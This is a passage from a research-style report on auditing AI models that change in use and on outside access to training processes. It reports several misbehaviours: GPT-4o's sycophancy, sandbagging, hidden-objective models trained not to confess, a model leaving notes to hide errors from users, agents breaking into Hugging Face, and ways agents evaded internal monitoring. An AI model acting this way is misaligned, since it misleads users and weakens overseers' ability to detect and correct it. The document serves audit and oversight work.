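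TTT-E2E starts again from W₀ for each new text. The stored file never changes, so a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) would match before and after use, even if the running model had updated its weights 128 times. The architecture may not reveal the updates either, since the methods described in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) write into feedforward weights a model already has. To find out whether the weights change, the auditor needs the code that runs the model.

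### How one update rule gives three kinds of attention

In earlier forms of test-time training, each layer contains a small model that learns to predict each token's attention value from its key. The layer then applies that model to the query to produce its output. Tandon and colleagues point out that this procedure can produce three well-known designs, depending on the kind of small model and where the system calculates the gradient.

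For example, suppose two tokens have the same key, 1, but different values, 2 and then 5. The small model has one weight, which starts at 0 and multiplies the key. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 1. A later token has the query 1.

| Design | How the memory learns | Output for the query |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Takes each gradient at the current weight, which goes from 0 to 2, then by 5 − 2 = 3 to 5 | 5, the newest value |
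| Linear attention | Takes each gradient at the starting weight, so the steps are 2 and 5 | 7, the sum |
| Self-attention | Has no weight; stores both pairs and averages their values by how well each key matches the query | 3.5, the average |

Self-attention resembles the nearest-neighbour program from the start of the report, since it keeps the examples and does its computation when a query arrives. DeltaNet is more like the program that stores only a slope. An ordinary transformer therefore holds something that changes with every token, but engineers call it a cache instead of weights. Whether "the weights change in use" depends partly on what is called a weight, so an auditor will learn more by asking how long the changed numbers last.

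### Whether test-time training is just linear attention

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that the small models inside these layers do not memorise values and look them up. Their best evidence comes from measuring the perplexity of LaCT, a published design of this type. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

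First, they reversed the inner updates, so that each step made the small model worse at predicting values, and retrained the whole network from scratch. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using each token's key in place of its query gave 16.18. Taking extra inner steps with a finished model improved the fit to the values but worsened the model's text predictions.

Liu and colleagues explain this with algebra. If the small model ends in a linear layer with no added constant, the output of the whole layer has the form

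output = φ(query) × (W₀ + sum of φ(key) × stored value)

where φ stands for the small model's earlier layers. Linear attention has the same form. Reversing the updates only changes the sign of the stored values, and the rest of the network can learn to change it back. In the example above, linear attention would hold −7 instead of 7, and a later layer would multiply by −1.

They also simplified LaCT one step at a time. Perplexity was lowest, at 15.93, when they updated only the last layer of the small model. Once they had reduced the design to standard linear attention, it was 16.80, which is 0.37 worse than the original. Most of the inner learning in LaCT therefore helped little.

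The algebra is weaker evidence than these experiments. In the general formula, φ changes as the small model's earlier layers update, and each stored value depends on the weights at that moment. Ordinary linear attention has neither property. Liu and colleagues show that a changing φ rules out the fast parallel calculation that linear attention allows. Like the rank-1 equivalence for prompts, the formula also does not show what the process achieves.

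The argument also leaves out TTT-E2E, which learns from the model's final predictions rather than from keys and values. Tandon and colleagues compared the two approaches in models with 760 million weights. The loss was 2.827 with no updates, 2.818 with key-value updates and 2.805 with TTT-E2E.

Some evidence suggests that a more complex memory can be worth having. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) calculates the updates of a two-layer memory largely in parallel. Its model with 1.3 billion weights had a perplexity of 15.21, compared with 15.42 for Mamba-2 and 15.78 for Gated DeltaNet, both of which have linear memories. It also scored 62.8% on a test of extracting facts from web pages, while the other two scored 56.7% and 59.0%. But Loo and colleagues trained each version of ParaTTT only once and did not give the designs equal computing power. In a smaller comparison, ParaTTT trained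 at about a third of the speed of the linear designs.

This dispute matters less for condition 4 than it might seem. Linear attention also has a memory that changes with every token, and ParaTTT resets its changes to zero at the start of each text. Under either description, the system changes while processing a document and returns to its initial state before the next one.

### Training on a single problem

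Test-time training can also train a model on its own many attempts at one hard problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TTT-Discover, in which a run has 50 steps and costs about $500. At each step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates a rank-32 adapter. The system also saves earlier solutions and gives promising ones back to the model to improve.

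Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a researcher who wants a record needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. If three attempts score 1, a fourth scores 2 and β is 3, the fourth gets 87% of the weight. (The real system adjusts β as it goes.)

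Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on almost every problem they tried. One was code for Nvidia's H100 chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Another was a tighter bound on a mathematical problem posed by Erdős, down from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

Such a result is hard to attribute to a particular set of weights. The system returns the best of all 25,600 attempts, whichever step it came from. Suppose the winning code appeared at step 30 and improved on a solution from step 12. Two versions of the adapter then contributed to it, and the final adapter from step 50 might never produce it. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b gets the weights from before step 1.

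Anyone can time the code or check the bound without the model, so the result can be verified without knowing whether the weights changed. But a researcher who makes a claim about the model's ability should name the base model, the training procedure and the step, and save the adapter from that step and the earlier solution that the winning attempt started from. The researcher should also report how well the unchanged model does with the same number of attempts, a comparison that Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran for every problem. Without this comparison, readers can't tell whether the record came from learning or from making 25,600 attempts.

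The final adapter needs its own tests before it is used for other work. Its training rewarded one exceptional answer to one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a model can produce one even when most of its attempts are poor.

### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of these methods and argues that models and optimisers are fundamentally the same kind of thing. In this view, each is a memory that compresses a stream of data. A model's layers compress tokens, an optimiser compresses gradients, and they differ in how often they update.

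Momentum is a good example. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves the weights according to m instead of the latest gradient g. A common rule is

m_new = 0.9m + 0.1g

Now treat m as a tiny model whose task is to predict g, with the loss ½(m − g)². The gradient of this loss is m − g, so a gradient step of size 0.1 gives

m − 0.1(m − g) = 0.9m + 0.1g

The two rules are identical. If m starts at 0 and the gradients are 4, 4 and 0, both rules change m to 0.4, 0.76 and then 0.684. Training with momentum therefore contains two learning processes, one that fits m to the gradients and one that uses m to fit the weights to the data. They work on different timescales, since m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, while the weights reflect the whole run.

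Behrouz and colleagues treat Adam the same way. They also describe pre-training as in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set. A finished transformer then has parts that run at two extreme speeds, because attention responds to every token and the feedforward layers never change. They propose adding a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates in between, for instance one every 100 tokens and another every 10,000.

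Their Hope model combines such a chain with a component that learns its own update rule. It builds on Titans, a design that updates its memory while running (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025, *Titans + MIRAS*). According to IBM, in Google's tests Hope predicted text better and answered common-sense questions more accurately than a standard transformer and several designs with fixed-size memories. It also beat Mamba 2 and an earlier form of test-time training at finding facts in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier.

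The momentum calculation predicts nothing new, because both descriptions give the same numbers. But Nested Learning also suggests designs that could fail when tested, such as optimisers that store more information about past gradients than a running average does.

Its most useful prediction is that blocks with intermediate speeds will reduce forgetting. A fair test would train models of the same size on the same data with the same computing power, and vary only how often the blocks update. Comparing Hope with a transformer can't isolate the effect of update frequency, because Hope also has the self-modifying component. That component may be difficult to transfer to other tasks. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applied the design to images and found the unrestricted self-modifying update unstable, so it added a control on the step size.

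### What remains after a session

The effects of a session can last in several places, and each needs a different reset.

| What the session changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary weights, as in TTT-E2E | Until the text ends | Start a new text |
| A generated adapter | One query, unless someone saves it | Delete the adapter |
| A memory file | Until the user or the system edits it | Delete the file or switch memory off |
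| A saved prompt | Until someone edits it | Clear the prompt |
| Long-term weights | Until the next training | Reload an earlier checkpoint |

A generated adapter comes from a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) trained hypernetworks that produce an adapter for a user's query in one pass, without calculating gradients. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and it answers with the adapter attached. Because the hypernetwork is a trained part of the learning method, this design fails condition 3 as well.

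Khan and colleagues' main version produces a range of possible adapters for each query. The system can use their average, or it can draw several adapters, answer with each and choose the most common answer. If it draws them at random, two people who ask the same question may get answers from different weights. Adapters made for one set of queries also worked on other queries of the same kind. A developer could therefore keep them for later use, which would make a change meant for one answer permanent.

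Memory files and saved prompts work through the context. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* notes that a system with an external memory still has to put what it retrieves back into the model's context. If the clothing shop's product had saved a note that K2 means damaged goods, it could add the note to each new prompt, and the model would probably answer correctly. A saved prompt works the same way, except that a person usually writes it.

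Some researchers are trying to move what a model picks up in use into its lasting weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Behrouz and Mirrokni published on Google's research blog on October 27, 2026. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast-changing parts. During a scheduled "sleep", it takes no input while the system opens up unused experts in a mixture-of-experts design, trains them to reproduce what the fast-changing parts held, and then clears those parts. The model also generates practice examples that mix different subjects, and the system fine-tunes it on the ones that pass a filter.

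In one test, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning and in-context learning both led to forgetting. This is research, not a feature of a released product, and people set the architecture and training rules in advance. Lee, McLeish and colleagues study a related method in *Language Models Need Sleep* that turns recent context into lasting weights before the system clears its cache.

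If a product worked this way, starting a new conversation would no longer undo the changes made by the last one. To undo them, the developer would have to keep a checkpoint from before each sleep phase, as with Fan and colleagues' self-editing model.

### What deployed products keep

The best-documented chatbots save notes about their users without changing the weights. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the feature stored only facts that users asked it to remember. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported a much-improved version in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* explains that the new version works in the background, turning past conversations into a written profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. The new version also updates old entries, for instance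 after a user returns from a trip.

The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's success rate for recalling facts was 41.5% in 2024, 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new version. The rate for keeping information up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. With the new version, about one fact in six was still missing or wrong, so two users who had told ChatGPT the same things could get different answers. Users can read and correct the profile, and can separately switch off saved memories and references to past chats.

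Similarly, Claude in early 2026 kept information from chats in a separate database and looked it up when needed, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. The article adds that developers freeze the weights of frontier models when they deploy them, so praising an answer in a chat doesn't change the weights.

Weights do change in some products for businesses. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for Gemini models. Inc. Russia reports that a platform from the start-up Trajectory collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains the customer's copy of an open model. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the details of contract analysis and company valuation. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec developed so that factory vision systems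 can adapt to changing production conditions.

| Product | What use can change | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2026 | A written profile of the user | No |
| Claude, early 2026 | A separate database of chat information | No |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | An adapter, if the customer trains one | The original weights stay fixed |
| Open models on Trajectory | The customer's copy of the model | Yes, through automatic retraining |

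Automatic retraining produces a series of new models rather than one model that changes during a conversation. An auditor can test each model if the developer saves it and gives it a version number.

Goodhart gives companies a reason to be cautious about weights that learn continuously. Companies trust a model with fixed weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", but a model that keeps learning could treat different users differently. Memory files already create some of this difference, but they are easier to inspect because a user can read them, unlike a weight change.

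### Repeating a test before use, after use and after a reset

Even without access to the weights, an auditor can find out what a product keeps by giving it the same test several times.

1. Choose a fixed test, such as 200 questions. Some should concern material that the product will meet during use, and others should check unrelated skills and refusals. Run the test several times on new accounts to see how much the score varies by chance.
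2. Use the product for a scripted session. For example, teach it the shop's codes and tell it repeatedly that its refusals are mistakes.
3. Repeat the test in the same conversation, then in a new one. If the product updates its memory in the background, wait for that to finish and test again.
4. Reset one thing at a time, repeating the test after each reset. Delete the memory file, clear the saved prompts, remove any adapters and, if possible, reload the original weights.
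5. Run the test on the same dates with an account that never had the session.

Suppose a product answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly at first, and repeated runs vary by about 3. After the session, it answers 150 correctly in the same conversation. If the score in a new conversation is back near 120, the improvement came only from the context or temporary weights. If the score is still 150 and falls to 121 once the auditor deletes the memory file, nearly all of the improvement came from the file. If deleting the file makes no difference, the product must be storing the information somewhere else, and the auditor should ask the developer where.

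The unused account shows whether the session caused the rise. If its score also rises to 150, the developer has probably updated the model for everyone, or what one user taught the product has reached another user.

A system that keeps learning may learn from the test itself and do better the second time just because it has seen the questions. The auditor can avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the system before each test. If that isn't possible, the auditor can put several accounts through the same session and test each only once.

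A normal score after a reset doesn't prove that the reset was complete, because the product may have kept something that none of the 200 questions test. A developer can check more thoroughly by comparing the running weights, any adapters and the memory file with copies saved before the session. For a system like TTT-E2E, the developer has to read the weights from the running program at the start of a new text, because the stored file would be the same even if the reset had failed.

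## Choosing whether to examine the finished model, the training process or both

Anyone with an account can test a product before and after a session, but an auditor needs private records to find out what a developer rewarded during training. Few auditors get everything they ask for, so they have to decide which questions matter most and what evidence they could use to answer them.

An auditor can examine the finished model, the training process or the organisation's controls. To examine the finished model, the auditor needs at least permission to send it prompts, and preferably its weights. Tests can measure how the model behaves, but they miss behaviour that no test triggers and reveal little about what caused the behaviour they find.

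To examine the training process, an auditor needs saved checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the model's scored practice attempts. The auditor can use these to see what the developer rewarded and whether a problem appeared partway through training. They don't show how the finished model will behave, because the effects of training are hard to predict from the data.

Controls are the tests, monitors and decisions that surround a model inside a company. To examine them, an auditor needs logs, incident reports, conversations with staff and permission to try to get past the monitors. The auditor can then judge whether a warning would reach someone able to act on it, but not how much harm the model would do if the controls failed.

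| Audit question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the model behave now? | Tests of the finished model, with the same system prompt, tools and prompt lengths as in the product |
| What was it rewarded for? | The reward signals and their relative weights, the judges' instructions, and a sample of scored attempts |
| Did a problem appear in training and then disappear? | Tests of intermediate checkpoints, and a log of what the developer changed in response |
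| Which models helped to make it? | Comparisons of weights for a starting model, and lineage records for teachers and judges |
| What will the next update do? | The planned changes to data and rewards, a trial run from the current checkpoint, and tests of the result |
| Would anyone notice misbehaviour and stop it? | Monitoring logs, deliberate attempts to evade the monitors, and records of past release decisions |

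### How much testing can uncover

Researchers study audits with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

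The result suggests that access matters, but one failure isn't enough to show how much, since the teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show how much of their success came from examining the model and how much from examining its training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger game with an AI investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

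The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Do they need the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
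| The same three techniques, with a second model writing many varied prompts | No | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Access to the internals helped with only some models. Success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but it stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could uncover good evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator sometimes ignored the tool, failed to pick out the useful results, or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

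How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference. The best technique, continuing plain text with varied prompts, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the training against confession explicitly penalised confessions. To judge how reassuring it is to find nothing, an auditor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

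AuditBench's results don't contradict those of the 2025 game, because none of AuditBench's tools gave the investigator the training data. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm, since every model had something to find, and an investigator required to make ten guesses would make ten even about a harmless model.

A harder case is a model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training worked better than questioning, since even a single correct demonstration of a task could restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.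 An auditor who can train a copy of the model can therefore run a useful test that isn't possible with prompts alone.

### Recovering training history from a model

The finished weights can contain evidence of how the model was trained. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method for finding the subject of recent fine-tuning. The researcher runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same unrelated text, then subtracts the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Amplifying this difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations makes that model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking might write about ovens after a prompt about football.

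This method needs both models, and it works best when the fine-tuning data cover one narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the data largely removes the trace. Commercial models go through many rounds of training on varied data, so their traces are probably weaker than those in laboratory examples. Some models in AuditBench were easy to find, perhaps partly because Sheshadri and colleagues had fine-tuned them on documents about a single behaviour.

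An auditor may also want to know whether one model began as a copy of another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test for this, which compares how similar two models are with how similar they would be if they had started from separate random weights. One way to make this comparison relies on the fact that swapping the nodes in a layer doesn't change a network's predictions.

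Suppose a layer has five nodes, which can be arranged in 120 orders. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the first, its nodes normally stay in the original order, so the stored order should match the first model best. If the two models started separately, each order is equally likely to match best, so the stored order has a 1/120 chance of doing so, or about 0.8%.

This probability, called a p-value, lets the auditor limit false matches. If the test's assumptions hold, an auditor who reports a match only when the p-value is 1% or less will wrongly link at most 1% of unrelated pairs. That could still mean ten false matches in 1,000 comparisons, so a large search needs a stricter threshold. There is no such guarantee for the rate of missed matches, although the tests remained effective when one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

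A developer who wants to hide a model's origin could defeat the exact test by shuffling the model's nodes or changing its architecture. A second test begins by aligning the corresponding parts of the two models, so it can find a match despite such changes, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can also identify shared parts, such as the layers common to Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B.

### A reward change that passed the tests

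In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as signals for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

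Changing the weight given to each signal can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, gave the model to a small number of users and had experienced staff talk to it. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout started on a Thursday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

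An auditor who knew about the new reward signal would have had good reason to test for flattery, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. The auditor would also have seen that the trial with users was a weak check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve.

But access to the training process would not have been enough to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI's own staff knew about the reward signal and had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but had no release test for it. A good test of the finished model might have caught it without any training records. The company's controls also failed, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts when it decided to release the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release,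 even when the measurements look good.

### What examining the training process involves

The most detailed proposal for examining training is *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model could pass every test of the finished model if it chose carefully when to misbehave and nobody could follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks an earlier checkpoint would likely be less careful or easier to understand, but says it is very uncertain about this.

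The simplest way to examine the training process is to test intermediate checkpoints. Suppose that, at four successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning mentions how to please the grader in 1%, 12%, 3% and 0% of attempts. An auditor who saw only the last checkpoint would find no such mentions, and so would have no reason to ask why they became rarer after the second.

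The answer might be in a record of the developer's interventions, which Apollo wants outsiders to review. The developer may have repaired a faulty grader and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which would remove the cause. Or it may have trained the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning, which might only teach it not to mention the grader. Apollo warns that many reasonable interventions can add up to training against the signs reviewers rely on.

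The most intrusive examination covers the training data, including the graders and the model's scored attempts. Testing a checkpoint can show that a model schemes in an artificial situation, but not whether it schemed during training and was rewarded for it. The data can also help distinguish a single faulty dataset from a training pressure spread across hundreds of tasks, which is much harder to remove. Apollo suspects that developers, who are under pressure to release, would tend to decide that a problem was the kind that is easy to fix.

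There is already some evidence that checkpoints are informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

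Developers have also disclosed training faults that a test of the final model might not reveal. Section headings in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, include training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and exposing the model's reasoning to grading pressure. If graders see a model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that graders like. An auditor who doesn't know that graders saw the reasoning could trust it too much.

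### Documents that record methods

Most public documentation describes finished models. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that cover a model's intended uses and its test results, including those for different groups of people. A model card for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could have accurately reported every test OpenAI ran without revealing the new reward signal used in training.

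Method cards, which Adkins and colleagues proposed in 2022, describe a method instead of a model. They give engineers instructions for applying the method and for avoiding or fixing its common faults. A method card for training on user ratings might note that users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and include a recommended test for sycophancy. But an auditor couldn't learn from the card how a particular company had used the ratings, or how much weight it had given them.

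Reward reports are closer to what an auditor of a changing system needs. Gilbert and colleagues proposed them in the same year as living documents that record what a system optimises for, the assumptions behind that choice, and each later change. For the GPT-4o update, an entry could have looked like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Add thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward |
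| Weight | The new signal's share of the total reward, and the shares before the change |
| Assumption | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
| Known risk | Users may reward agreement |
| Test | Compare how often the old and new models endorse a user's mistaken claim |
| Condition for reversing the change | A rise in that rate above a limit set in advance |

The entry would have helped only if someone had written it honestly and acted on it. It also has to cover the combination of changes released together, because each of OpenAI's changes looked harmless on its own. Apollo's proposed record of interventions would add what the developer did during the run, which no one could write down beforehand.

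### What outside assessors examine now

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks, because companies use models internally long before release. Its example is a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

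In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. They would examine "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes" and whether the company keeps its safety commitments (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement in October, with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level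 access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In October, METR also published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It wasn't persuaded that alignment training or safeguards would be enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

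This review examined the company's argument and controls more than any one model. Its conclusion could therefore stop being true even if the controls stayed the same, because a more capable model would remove the main reason to think the risk is low.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

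| Assessor | What it examines | Main object |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, scored attempts and monitoring records | Training process |
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect it | All three |
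| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training runs | Training process |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Controls |

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's earlier work at the company is closer to an examination of controls. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also learned that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began, which no examination of a finished model would have revealed.

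Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access to OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, selected tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They are not allowed to publish results about internal models. The full findings, including those the public can't see, go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management.

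Access to people is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The messages matter especially for controls, because warnings like the GPT-4o testers' doubts might appear in them but not in a table of results.

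In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what their agreement covers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI understood the agreement to cover only one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said it included the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused.

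The scope of the examination determines which of Apollo's claims it can support. Evidence from one reinforcement learning run might show that the run didn't reward subversion, but it couldn't rule out that the model's earlier fine-tuning encouraged subversion or that models had attempted it in internal use.

The US government's plans concentrate on controls. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. A company with good controls can still train a model badly, so an auditor who confirms that the company meets the standards will still need evidence about the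 model itself.

### Whether access to the training process is worth its cost

Critics can object that examining the training process takes scarce experts, exposes valuable secrets and can't replace tests of behaviour.

This work requires many experts. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up. The volume of transcripts supports his concern. If six people each read 50 agent transcripts a day, five days a week, they would read 1,500 a week, or 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's systems flagged each week in August, and would have no time for anything else.

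Examining the training process may add less time than it seems. Apollo Research notes that testing a final checkpoint can delay a release, while examining training can happen as the model trains. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it intends to carry out such examinations itself, but the argument holds for any work an assessor can do before the final checkpoint exists.

Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect them by having auditors study them on its own computers and limiting how much data they can take away. But an algorithm or a list of data sources may fit in a few sentences, which an auditor could remember. Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection, as they are for financial auditors, who also see sensitive information.

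Developers can reduce the risk further by sharing less. If two neighbouring checkpoints behave very differently, the auditor may need only the data from between them. The developer can also share an older training run, or apply the auditor's grading instructions to its own data and return only the scores. Returning only scores protects the data best, but the auditor then can't see which examples the instructions misjudged.

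Even when evaluators have full access, the public may have little to check. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR, in its study of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, saw internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models. But the published version omits most of the strongest evidence, so readers must rely on METR's judgement and independence. Gyges doubts METR's independence, citing social ties between its staff and AI companies and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

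Access to the training process is no substitute for testing the finished model. Even experts who read fine-tuning datasets often fail to predict their effects, which also vary with the starting model. Training records with no apparent problems are therefore not enough reason to approve a model.

Training records are still useful because they help an auditor choose which tests to run. A model can fail in far more ways than anyone can test for, and a new reward signal or a spike in some behaviour at one checkpoint narrows the search. The records are also some of the only evidence available if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, since repeating those tests would give the same misleading result.

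An auditor with a small budget should start with the finished model, then ask for the developer's log of interventions and the results of a fixed set of tests on intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run those tests itself, so it doesn't have to hand over training data for either request. If the results show a sudden change, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for the data behind it. For a system that acts inside the company before release, such as a research agent, the auditor should examine the monitors first, because the agent could do harm before a finished model exists.

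## Deciding when a changed model needs a new examination

An audit's findings describe the version of a model the auditor examined, but developers may replace that version within months or even hours. Someone then has to decide whether the findings still apply to the new version. A rule for this could be based on the weights, the compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the behaviour or the training method.

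The weights are the easiest to check, because a file's checksum changes whenever any weight does. But a checksum can't distinguish a trivial change from a serious one. It also stays the same when a developer rewrites the system prompt, or when a system changes temporary weights within a session. None of the laws and company policies below relies on checksums.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

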